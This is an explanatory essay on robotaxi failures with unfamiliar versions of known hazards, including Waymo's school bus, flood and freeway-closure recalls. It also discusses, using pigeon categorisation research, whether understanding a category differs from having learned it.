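Robotaxis have now driven far enough for wrong expectations to show up on real streets as well as in tests. Regulators' files describe several kinds of hazard that the cars must have met many times but handled badly in a new version. The files are usually clearer about what the car did than about why.

### Stopped school buses

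When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. Drivers behind it, and on most undivided roads those coming the other way, must stop and wait until the arm is back in. Waymo's cars had surely met this often, having driven more than 100 million miles by October 2025. That month the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a media report of a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta on 22 September. NHTSA considers earlier incidents of the same kind likely (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*).

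Waymo gave its explanation in the recall notice it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had designed them not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a waiting car could calculate that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and it would then move off to clear the path.

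The cars had noticed the bus and begun to respond correctly, so the fault lay in prediction and planning. A wrong prediction triggered a rule about giving way to priority vehicles, which overrode the rule about waiting. The buses were the same as before. Part of the change was in the car, as it was with nuTonomy's quiet electric cars and the Boston gulls. The priority-vehicle rule was older than the August release but had not caused this behaviour until then, so a good record with one version of the software may not carry over to the next.

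Waymo's engineers found the fault in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The company linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions. A week after the update, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). She asked whether the company would stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses, as the district had requested. Waymo declined. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

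The violations continued, and Austin's count had reached 24 by mid-January, as Ekbatani (2026) reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another on 25 March. Waymo had meanwhile tried to learn from more examples. It tested its software on the district's buses in December and, in a statement quoted in Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, mentioned collecting data with the district on different light patterns. Waymo has not published when this data went into its training, so the March violation does not show that the data was useless.

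One later violation had a different cause from the one in the recall. The NTSB, which investigates crashes, used video to reconstruct it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo came towards a school bus that was loading children on a road with two lanes each way. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

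Here the software stopped correctly but could not confirm what it had detected, and the safeguard for such doubts failed. Koopman's case for remote helpers depends on cars detecting when they need help, and this car did. Human drivers also passed the bus that morning, in five ordinary passenger cars. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet named a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the 2025 update had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the public version of the filing leaves out the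 total number of incidents.

Without the total, "most" is hard to interpret. Only eight weeks passed between the first event that Waymo traced to the fault and the end of the update, whereas almost a year passed between the update and the inquiry, and the fleet was growing. Even if the update sharply cut the rate of violations, most of them could still have happened after it. The later incidents do show that the update didn't solve the whole problem. Waymo has reported no further violations since March, which is encouraging, but schools were on holiday for part of that time.

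Human drivers often pass school buses illegally, an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States (Education Week, 2026). Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about 13 violations per million miles, or 1,300 in the 100 million miles that Waymo had driven by the autumn of 2025. The Austin and Atlanta school districts had together recorded 33 Waymo violations by late January. This crude comparison makes Waymo's claim to be better than people plausible but doesn't prove it, because it sets a national estimate against the records of two school districts.

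### A cat under the car and an officer out of sight

On 27 October 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco killed KitKat, a cat that lived in a corner shop in the Mission District. A fleet that drives all day in San Francisco must have passed a great many cats, but this cat's position was new. It had gone under the car while it was stopped at the kerb. Surveillance video that the New York Times later published shows a woman crouching beside the car, trying to coax the cat out, before the car pulls away.

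The video does not show which task failed. The sensors may never have picked up the cat, or the software may have detected it in front of the car and stopped accounting for it once it was underneath. A human driver could also have missed the cat, but the crouching woman was a clue to a hidden hazard, and a driver who saw her would probably have waited to find out what she was doing.

A collision on 8 May 2026 is better evidence of trouble with things that go out of sight. A Waymo stopped at an intersection when a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled it to. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the recall filing, passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The car had recognised the officer and obeyed the signal,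 but it should have kept waiting after the officer was hidden from view. Uber's software in Tempe had a related fault, because it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her label.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November.

A collision with a bird is closer to the pigeon problem than one with a cat. In 2026 a car operated by Avride, another robotaxi company, killed a duck in Austin. The car may have predicted that the duck would get out of the way, which mallards often fail to do when a vehicle approaches. But the death alone is just as consistent with the car never detecting the duck, or detecting it without having room to brake safely.

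Elon Musk, whose company Tesla relies on cameras for its robotaxis, spoke in October 2026 of grey cats on grey asphalt at night. For a camera, detecting them is the same problem as detecting grey birds at dusk. Lidar supplies its own light and depends much less on colour.

### Water, smoke and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The Next Web (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. Waymo's cars had surely met wet roads and puddles before, and slowing down is a good response to a puddle. This water was deeper, and the car should have stopped. The report makes it unusually clear that the car failed in choosing how to respond, since it had already detected the danger.

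Slowing down was not enough here, though it had been for the skateboarder with the dog. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars. As a first remedy, it changed its maps and weather rules to keep the cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This did not teach the cars anything about water, and the company kept working on a permanent fix. In May it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

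In the incident behind Zoox's smoke recall, by contrast, at least part of the failure was in noticing the hazard. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi reached a fire hidden by heavy smoke. It drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

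There were no cones around the fire when the Zoox arrived. Firefighters later placed them across two of the three lanes. Similarly, in Fail2Drive, a planner drove into a construction site once the researchers had removed its usual markers, including cones. The Zoox might have stopped in time if cones had been there from the start, but a single event can't show that it depended on them, and thick smoke is a separate difficulty.

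Zoox searched its records and found no other event of this kind, which suggests that the case belongs to the long tail. But in a letter cited in Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*, the head of NHTSA told companies that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". Fires are common in a city, but smoke that hides a fire engine in a lane without cones is much less so. Whether the car had met this kind of hazard before depends on how broadly the kind is defined.

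Closed freeway lanes have caused Waymo the most trouble. Cones and closure signs are common in cities, where an earlier Waymo car got stuck beside cones that did not block its road. On freeways, the cars made the opposite mistake and drove into closed areas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such events. In April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

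Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The first is a fault in perception and the second a fault in planning, and the public record does not show how many of the Bay Area cars had each. Waymo had issued an earlier recall over collisions with chains and gates, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* also leaves open whether the cause was how the software detected the object or how it responded.

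Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next to arrive is likely to do the same. The thirteen incidents may therefore involve only a few new versions of the hazard. Shared software also helps after a fix, since one update reaches all the cars.

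In June Waymo updated its software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow down when a car might be in one. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo's cars between 1 October and 9 November. Three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo also suspended freeway trips elsewhere. A week later it recalled all 4,488 of its cars, although it did not yet have a remedy.

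The department stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had corrected the problems from May. As with the school buses, Waymo repaired a fault and its cars then met the same hazard in a form that the repair did not cover. The repairs may still have helped, but nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures its cars handled correctly between June and November. Waymo could also overcorrect. If its cars braked at every stray cone on a freeway, phantom braking would return at much higher speeds.

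### How the average can be good all the same

Despite these failures, Waymo's overall record is strong. Its own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

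Most of the failures described above would not change the 82 per cent figure, which is based only on injuries to people. No one was hurt in the flood or the smoke, Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus fault or the closed lanes, and animal deaths are not counted. A car can repeatedly break a rule that protects children before a child is in the way, and until then an injury rate does not reflect the danger.

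Even if every failure led to a crash, the average could stay good, because common situations dominate it. Suppose that human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 98 of them in common situations, such as rear-end collisions and turns at junctions, and 2 in unusual ones. The robotaxi figures are invented too:

| Situation | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 98 | 14 |
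| Unusual | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 18 |

The robotaxis have 82 per cent fewer crashes overall but twice as many in unusual situations. The overall figure matters most to a passenger choosing how to get home, but judging whether the car can handle a new version of a hazard requires the figure for unusual situations, which no company publishes.

People also crash for reasons that have little to do with novelty. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, studied more than 5,000 crashes and estimated in 2020 that about a third were caused by errors of perception, such as distraction, or by drivers who were drunk, asleep or otherwise incapacitated. A self-driving car could be expected to avoid those. The rest also involved choices such as driving too fast for the conditions, which a car avoids only if its developers put safety ahead of speed. Waymo's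 82 per cent is well above a third, which suggests that its cars avoid many of these crashes too, though the institute and Waymo counted different crashes. A self-driving car can be much safer than people overall because it avoids crashes caused by drink, distraction and speeding, and still fail at a closed ramp that almost any sober driver would recognise.

Companies sometimes answer a question about one hazard with a broader safety statistic. When an Austin television station asked about a school bus violation, Waymo replied that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. That figure helps in judging whether Austin is better off with Waymo's cars, but it doesn't measure whether they stop for school buses.

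News reports distort the picture in the other direction, because local news covers robotaxis that pass school buses but not those that wait properly. All 519 of Austin's school buses have cameras, according to Ekbatani, so the district could document violations that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. Austin's count is high partly because of these cameras, and counts in other cities may be low partly because they lack them. Counts also rise as fleets grow. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, even though the rate per mile was falling.

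The evidence doesn't include the number of variants that the cars handled well. The 24 violations by Waymo's cars in Austin would be a failure rate of 2.4 per cent if the cars had met 1,000 stopped school buses by mid-January, but 0.024 per cent if they had met 100,000. Waymo presumably has the number of encounters, and could break it down by lighting, road layout and software version. The evidence on birds is even less complete. It includes one success, the Waymo ride on which the car stopped for pigeons, but when a robotaxi deals correctly with a flock, there is normally no public record.

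## How does understanding a category differ from having learned it?

A robotaxi that slows down for pigeons and drives on once they have gone may have a reliable habit, or it may have some grasp of what pigeons are and why they leave. We could not tell which from even a complete record of every flock that robotaxis have met. Critics often say that self-driving cars lack understanding, but checking that claim requires a way to tell understanding from learning.

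As a working distinction, a system that has learned a category can sort new cases that resemble old ones. A system that understands the category can also infer properties it can't observe, predict what will happen when conditions change, explain what it has observed, and use its knowledge in a new task.

A learner can sort examples into the right categories without understanding those categories. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* lists experiments in which pigeons learned to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones, and malignant from benign breast tissue in microscope images. A pigeon that sorts the tissue correctly has learned the category, but nobody supposes that it could infer which patient needs treatment.

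### Four tests for a car

| Test | Scene | Answer from a learned category | Answer from understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen properties | A pigeon stands in the lane with one wing dragging. | It is a pigeon, so it will fly off. | It probably can't fly, so it may stay or walk. |
| Changed conditions | A flock stands behind the glass wall of a bus shelter. | Birds this close to the lane may enter it. | The glass blocks their direct way into the lane. |
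| Explanation | A flock stays put as the car approaches. | Some flocks stay. | Somebody has thrown bread, and the birds will probably leave when it is gone. |
| New task | Pigeons burst upwards from behind a parked van. | The birds are leaving the road. | Something startled them and may come out next. |

The glass is the hardest of these to cover with recordings. A person who has never seen pigeons in a bus shelter can still work out the answer by combining two facts, that pigeons fly or walk and that glass is solid. The answer depends on how the glass affects the birds' movement, so recognising the pigeons and the glass is not enough.

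A company could train a system to pass any of these tests. If it collected 500 recordings of pigeons with dragging wings, the system could learn that such birds stay where they are, but that would be another learned category. Passing a test is therefore evidence of understanding only if the training data did not cover the answer. A good explanation is also weak evidence by itself, since some driving models name a hazard correctly and then fail to brake for it.

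### Mitchell's argument

In a 2019 essay, available in full as The Next Web's *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021), Mitchell argues from three premises that cars need more than learned categories.

Driving needs common sense because no list of objects and responses could cover everything that turns up in a street. Mitchell describes common sense as broad knowledge about the world and the ability to adapt it to new circumstances. For example, a driver who sees a ball bounce into the road expects that a child or a dog may follow.

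The second premise is that common sense depends on core knowledge, Mitchell's term for the mostly unspoken knowledge about objects, animals and people that humans are born with or pick up by living in the world.

According to the third premise, training on examples does not supply this knowledge. The networks Mitchell describes start with no concepts and passively learn statistical patterns from labelled data. Children start with some basic concepts, and they explore, test their ideas about causes and get adults to teach them. Writing the knowledge down for a machine doesn't work either, because much of it is unwritten and people are not aware of having it.

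Mitchell concludes that more training data or more rules for unusual situations probably won't make cars trustworthy, and that engineers may need to design machines that learn more like babies.

The first premise now looks too strong for ordinary driving. Mitchell expected a lack of common sense to be the main obstacle to the wide use of fully autonomous cars, yet Waymo runs a large driverless fleet with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Either Waymo's cars have more common sense than Mitchell thought possible, or most driving needs less of it. The premise is much more convincing for unusual situations, such as the flooded road in San Antonio, where the car detected the water but still drove into it.

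The third premise fits the networks of 2019 better than those of 2026. A driving model built on a network pretrained on video and text is not a blank slate when its driving training begins. The premise is also based on how children learn, but even if children acquire common sense by exploring, a machine might acquire it in some other way. Mitchell allows for this by writing "probably" and "I suspect" at the crucial points.

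### What babies know

The idea of core knowledge comes largely from Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) describes six systems that guide infants' learning and keep working throughout life, covering places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Like perception, these systems operate automatically and unconsciously, but they concern things that nobody can perceive directly, such as the solidity of an object one has not touched or the goal behind someone's action.

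Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long babies look at things, since they tend to look longer when something has changed in an informative way. In one experiment, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-old babies a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers removed the block to reveal either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. Babies who had seen a stationary rod looked at both for the same length of time, so they had apparently assumed neither one rod nor two. If the visible ends had moved back and forth together, the babies took them as parts of one connected object.

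Young infants also treat objects as solid and as continuing to exist when out of sight, but these abilities have gaps. When researchers showed infants two quite different objects appearing in turn from behind a screen and then removed the screen, the infants were no more surprised to see one object than two.

Core knowledge of this kind would help a car. The Waymo that rolled forward after traffic hid a police officer had stopped accounting for someone who was still there, and babies only a few months old expect hidden things to persist. Core knowledge would include the expectations that a flock of pigeons behind a van still exists, that the birds are solid and that they move towards their own goals. It would not include the facts that a dragging wing prevents flight or that bread keeps pigeons in place. People learn those facts from experience or from other people, so even if Mitchell's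 second premise is right, core knowledge is only the foundation of what a driver needs.

Spelke's research also makes it harder to draw a line between human understanding and animal learning. Newly hatched chicks showed the same abilities with objects as newborn babies, and Spelke concludes that core knowledge is probably very old and shared by many animals, including birds. It is also not always clear what counts as innate. Before mice are born, their eyes produce patterns of activity that resemble what an animal sees as it moves forward. Spelke suggests that this activity may help to build or sharpen the mouse's depth perception before it has seen anything, a little like training a network in a simulator before its first drive.

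### Pratt's teenagers

Gill Pratt, chief executive of the Toyota Research Institute, made a well-known version of the same argument in an interview with Ross for IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*. He compared a mother holding a child's hand at a corner with two teenagers carrying skateboards. A driver instantly judges the teenagers more likely to cross against the light. Pratt says the driver can do this because they understand what it is to be a teenager or a mother, not because they have seen 100,000 cases of young people.

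Pratt then conceded that a network could match the driver's judgement if somebody trained it on such data, which weakens the contrast. "But you'd have to know to do it," Pratt added. The advantage of understanding would then be that it works for cases nobody thought to prepare for. The crash in Tempe fits this description, since Uber's operators knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, but the software did not include crossing there as a possible goal for a pedestrian.

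Pratt offers the example as an intuition, without measurements, and nobody in the interview checks whether such teenagers really jaywalk more often. A judgement based on blue hair and a skateboard could be a stereotype. An adult driver has also met thousands of teenagers, so the example does not show whether the driver is relying on understanding or on long experience. The example is even less helpful for birds, because adult drivers were once teenagers themselves but know about pigeons only from watching them or hearing about them.

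Understanding may simply be very broad learning. Somebody who has watched birds, broken an arm, thrown bread to ducks and walked into a glass door can draw on all of these experiences when a pigeon stays in the road. No single memory matches the scene, but together they may be enough to understand it. On this view, a car that has learned only from driving recordings lacks breadth, and wider training could provide it.

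Human drivers also rely heavily on habit. They illegally pass stopped school buses millions of times a year, although they presumably understand what the buses are for. In the experiment by DeVault and colleagues, almost none of the pigeons started early enough to get out of the way, which contradicts even Mitchell's example of common sense, that the birds will fly away. The driver's expectation may itself be a habit, formed by seeing many flocks escape and paying little attention to how narrowly they did.

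### Pigeons as pupils

Neither side can observe understanding directly, so both have to rely on behaviour in well-chosen tests. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with pigeons, which can't explain their answers, and have argued for decades about whether birds that sort photographs have a concept or just a good memory.

The dispute began with an experiment by Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland in 1964. Urcuioli's *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence* describes how they gave hungry pigeons food for pecking at photographs that contained people, but not for pecking at others. The people varied in number, size, clothing and position. The pigeons soon pecked mainly at the photographs with people in them, and they did the same with photographs they had never seen. Rote memory could explain their success with the familiar photographs but not with the new ones, which the pigeons could not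 have memorised.

Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, repeated the idea with trees, water and one particular woman. The tree experiment used 1,840 pictures from all four seasons, and the pictures without trees included a stick of celery and a vine on a wall. The researchers measured success with an index:

p = U / (n₁ × n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of pictures with a tree and n₂ the number without. If each tree picture is paired with each picture without a tree, *U* is the number of pairs in which the pigeon pecked faster at the tree picture. Random pecking gives an index of 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. With 40 pictures of each sort there are 1,600 pairs, so a pigeon that gets 1,360 of them right scores 0.85, which was about the average for new pictures of trees. The average was 0.79 for new pictures of water and also for new pictures of the woman. The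 pigeons did no worse on new pictures than in ordinary sessions that mixed old and new.

Herrnstein and colleagues doubted in 1976 that anyone could yet instruct a machine to identify acorns or cats. Image classifiers now do so routinely. Sorting new photographs was an impressive result for a bird, but it shows only that the bird had learned the category, as does a car's recognition of its ten-thousandth flock.

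#### How much can a pigeon memorise?

An animal's success with familiar pictures is poor evidence that it has learned a category, let alone understood one. William Vaughan and Sharon Greene reported in 1984 that pigeons could learn which 160 of 320 pictures earned food. According to Cook, Levison and colleagues (2005), in *Capacity and limits of associative memory in pigeons*, the rewarded pictures were chosen at random. There was therefore no category to discover, and rote memory explains the whole result.

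Cook and colleagues then looked for the limit. Over more than 700 sessions they gave two pigeons a growing pool of pictures, each randomly paired with a left or a right key. One bird was still correct 73 per cent of the time at the end. If it remembered a share *m* of the pictures and guessed the rest, half of its guesses would be right:

m + (1 − m) / 2 = 0.73, so m = 0.46

On that assumption, it remembered nearly half of a very large collection. A car's network has far more memory capacity than a pigeon's brain seems to need for this, so a car that scores perfectly on recorded flocks could simply have memorised them.

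Pigeons can also memorise examples even when they could use a rule. Ludwig Huber and colleagues trained pigeons to sort chessboard patterns by whether they were symmetrical, and found that the birds could switch to learning the individual patterns instead.

#### Real and arbitrary categories

Edward Wasserman and colleagues (1988) tested whether rote memory alone could explain how pigeons learn categories. The pigeons looked at pictures from four categories and pecked one of four keys. One group had a key for each category, for instance the top left key for every flower. A second group saw the same pictures, but the researchers assigned each picture a key at random, so two flowers could need different keys. If the birds had relied on rote memory alone, both groups should have learned equally fast. The second group learned much more slowly and remained less accurate. Rote memory can explain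 how the second group learned the task, but not why the first group did better.

In a related experiment, one key was correct for some of the flower pictures and a second key for the rest, and two other keys divided another category in the same way. A pigeon that guesses is right 25 per cent of the time, and one that has learned only which two keys go with flowers is right 50 per cent of the time. Doing better requires remembering individual pictures. *Mechanisms of object recognition* (Soto and Wasserman, 2014) reports that the birds learned the categories first and the individual pictures only later, although knowing only the categories earned them less food.

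A simple learning process can produce this order. Wasserman (2024), in *The pigeon as a model of complex visual processing and category learning*, describes a model in which each picture activates some elements shared across its category and others specific to that picture. After every peck, the model corrects the elements according to its error, much as gradient descent corrects the weights of a network. If a session shows 12 flowers once each, the common element gets 12 corrections and each flower's own element gets one, so the category is learned first. When pictures are assigned to keys arbitrarily, the corrections to the common element largely cancel out, and learning depends on the individual elements, which change more slowly. The same model can therefore learn both a category and single cases.

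Variety mattered for the birds, as it does for networks. Pigeons trained on one picture per category did no better than chance on new pictures, while those trained on 12 were very accurate. Larger sets took longer to learn, but the birds then did better on new pictures.

#### Hidden parts and new lessons

Aust and Huber tested what pigeons had learned about the people in photographs. In an experiment described by Soto and Wasserman, they placed people on familiar backgrounds that had previously meant no food. Pigeons that had earned food for pecking at people responded to the people and ignored the background, even when the people were new to them. Memory for whole pictures can't explain this, because the combinations were new. But pigeons that had earned food for pecking at pictures *without* people showed no preference when the person and background conflicted. Whether the birds learned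 the category therefore depended on which pictures the researchers rewarded.

In 2006 Aust and Huber trained pigeons on pictures of human figures with some body parts missing. The birds later responded more to pictures of the missing parts than to unrelated pictures. Rote memory can't explain that, and neither can simple resemblance to the training pictures, if the missing parts really had little in common with the rest of the body. The birds may have connected the photographs with real people, whose heads and hands they could have seen while being cared for. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the first of the four tests, inferring something the picture doesn't show, though the inference would be modest compared with predicting that an injured bird can't fly.

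The fourth test, use in a new task, produced mixed results. The psychologist Stephen Lea proposed in 1984 that an animal has a concept only if something it learns about some members of a category spreads to the others. Bhatt and Wasserman, in *Secondary generalization and categorization in pigeons*, taught pigeons categories and then retrained them to give new responses to some of the pictures. The birds mostly gave the old responses to the other 44 pictures, so they failed Lea's criterion. In later experiments, pigeons met the criterion after first learning to give the same response to two categories that looked quite different, such as people and flowers. When they then learned a new response to one category, it carried over to the other. Rote memory can explain the failure but not the successes, since the birds had never practised the new response on the test pictures.

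#### The pigeon as a machine

In *The pigeon as a machine*, Turner and Wasserman (2023) tested how much of this sorting a very simple process could explain. The pictures were striped discs that differed in the width and tilt of their stripes, so each disc could be plotted as a point on a map with two axes. Their computer model used only association and generalisation, and had two adjustable settings. After each right or wrong response to a disc, the model adjusted the link between that response and the disc's point on the map, as well as nearby points.

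ZDNET's *Don't diss the pigeons* reports that the accuracy of 24 pigeons rose from 55 to 95 per cent on some of the easier tasks and reached 68 per cent on harder ones. The model closely matched their learning curves.

One task changed the categories halfway through. Some discs kept their old answer, some came from a new part of the map, and some now had the opposite answer. An animal that had worked out the new rule should improve quickly on all three kinds. The pigeons stayed accurate on the unchanged discs, started near chance on the new ones and did much worse than chance on the reversed ones. They had to unlearn the old answers region by region, even in a version of the task that a simple rule would have solved.

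In another task, the two categories formed an inner and an outer ring on the map. Turner and Wasserman then tested the birds on discs from the hole in the middle and from beyond the outer ring, where they had no training. Accuracy there was higher than on the rings, as the model predicted. Between the rings, the birds were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

Association with similar discs can explain the success outside the rings, though rote memory of individual discs can't. A car's correct response outside the range of its training data therefore doesn't show that it understands the category. The new case may be further from the confusing ones than the training examples were. For example, a car might handle a flock of 200 pigeons more easily than a flock of twelve because the larger flock looks less like an empty road.

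Pigeons may sometimes do something cleverer, even though the model fits. Turner and Wasserman tried only one associative model and accept that pigeons might use other strategies under other conditions. The experiment also could not test whether pigeons can infer hidden properties or causes, because the striped discs had neither.

### Mitchell in 2026

Mitchell now recommends that AI researchers borrow methods from the study of animals and babies. In a 2026 Quanta Magazine podcast interview, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell recalls being surprised by how far training on huge amounts of language and images has taken AI. Five years earlier, Mitchell had told the same interviewer that machines could not transfer their brilliance beyond what they had trained on. Asked whether this was still true, Mitchell replied that large language models have trained on everything,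 so in a sense they don't have to transfer anything. "I don't know how to talk about this notion of transfer," Mitchell said of such models.

The same difficulty arises in driving. If a company trains a network only on its own recordings, it can search them for pigeons behind glass and establish whether the scene is new. It usually can't do this for a network pretrained on much of the internet, so a correct answer might come from combining facts about birds and glass, or from a video of that very situation. However, Mitchell limits what "everything" covers. Models may have trained on nearly all of mathematics, but clearly not on everything to do with being human, which includes much of what happens on a street.

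Two of Mitchell's six principles for testing AI apply here. One is to test novel variations of an item to see whether a good result holds. The other is to separate performance from competence. A student who has memorised a textbook solution performs well but fails on a slightly different problem, while a competent student may freeze in the exam from nerves. Likewise, a car might stop for pigeons only in familiar scenes, or it might have the right information about an obstacle but not use it when planning.

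Mitchell also wants more control experiments. Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when it could not see the questioner. It had been reading unconscious signals in people's faces. Mitchell compares the horse to an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams as intended, but could still answer them without the diagrams. Similarly, the planner in *Driving on Memory* scored well on a driving test without any camera images.

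The 2019 essay described "actual common sense" as something a machine might lack altogether. In 2026 Mitchell doubts that there is any single notion of real understanding, and mentions a philosopher who distinguished 25 types. A chatbot can write a coherent story and then answer questions about it in strange ways, so it understands along one dimension but not another. Deep understanding might just be understanding along many dimensions. Mitchell still thinks AI systems learn and reason very differently from people, but in this view understanding is more a matter of degree than it was in the 2019 essay.

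### Kind or degree?

The best argument for a difference in kind is that learners who understand a category revise what they know differently. A learner that only links situations to responses needs corrections near each case it gets wrong. Suppose a forecasting network has learned that pigeons leave the road, and the company moves its cars to a city where people feed pigeons on many streets. An associative learner would repeat the mistakes that pigeons made with the reversed discs and have to correct its forecasts scene by scene. A person told "people feed them here" could change every forecast at once, including those for streets they have never visited.

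Differences between species support this. People learn a sorting task much faster when a simple rule solves it, whereas *Categorization* reports that pigeons learned such tasks no faster than tasks without a simple rule. Pigeons also struggle with some relations that are obvious to us. In one experiment, they still couldn't tell whether a dot was inside or outside a closed curve after 49 sessions. They learned to do so only after the researchers coloured the inside red and then gradually darkened it, and even then they had limited success with new curves. The flock behind glass also involves a relation, since the answer depends on the birds and the glass together.

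One argument that understanding a category differs only in degree from having learned it is that simple learning can achieve a great deal. *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs* (Crair, 2025) traces reinforcement learning back to experiments in which psychologists trained animals with rewards. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the method, and colleagues including David Silver have argued that learning from rewards is enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero began with no experience of the board game Go and learned only from winning and losing. It rediscovered much of what people had worked out over thousands of years and found strategies that professionals then adopted, so in Go, at least, this kind of learning produced more than habits.

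Comparisons between animals also offer some support for the view that the difference is one of degree. Zentall (2008) concludes that animals can acquire a wide variety of concepts and that the processes behind them are probably quite similar. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* warns that equal scores don't prove that animals use the same processes, and recommends comparing error patterns as well. Even so, it finds virtually no evidence that pigeons solve complex tasks differently from monkeys.

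The difference these tests measure seems to be one of degree. Pigeons handled new photographs well, passed Lea's test under some conditions and failed it under others, and did badly when the answers were reversed. Any single dividing line between learning and understanding would be arbitrary. How a correction spreads may still distinguish two learning processes, but it doesn't neatly separate people from machines. The small vision-language model that Luo and colleagues tested chose acceptable strategies more often after a short written warning, without retraining. A system that has learned associations from text can evidently be corrected by a sentence, at least in part.

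Developers could test whether a driving model understands pigeons by telling it that people feed the birds in one district, or retraining it on a few flocks there, and then checking its forecasts for gulls, for other streets in the district and for pigeons behind glass. If the model understands pigeons, its forecasts should change in every case where the feeding would affect how the birds behave, and in no others.
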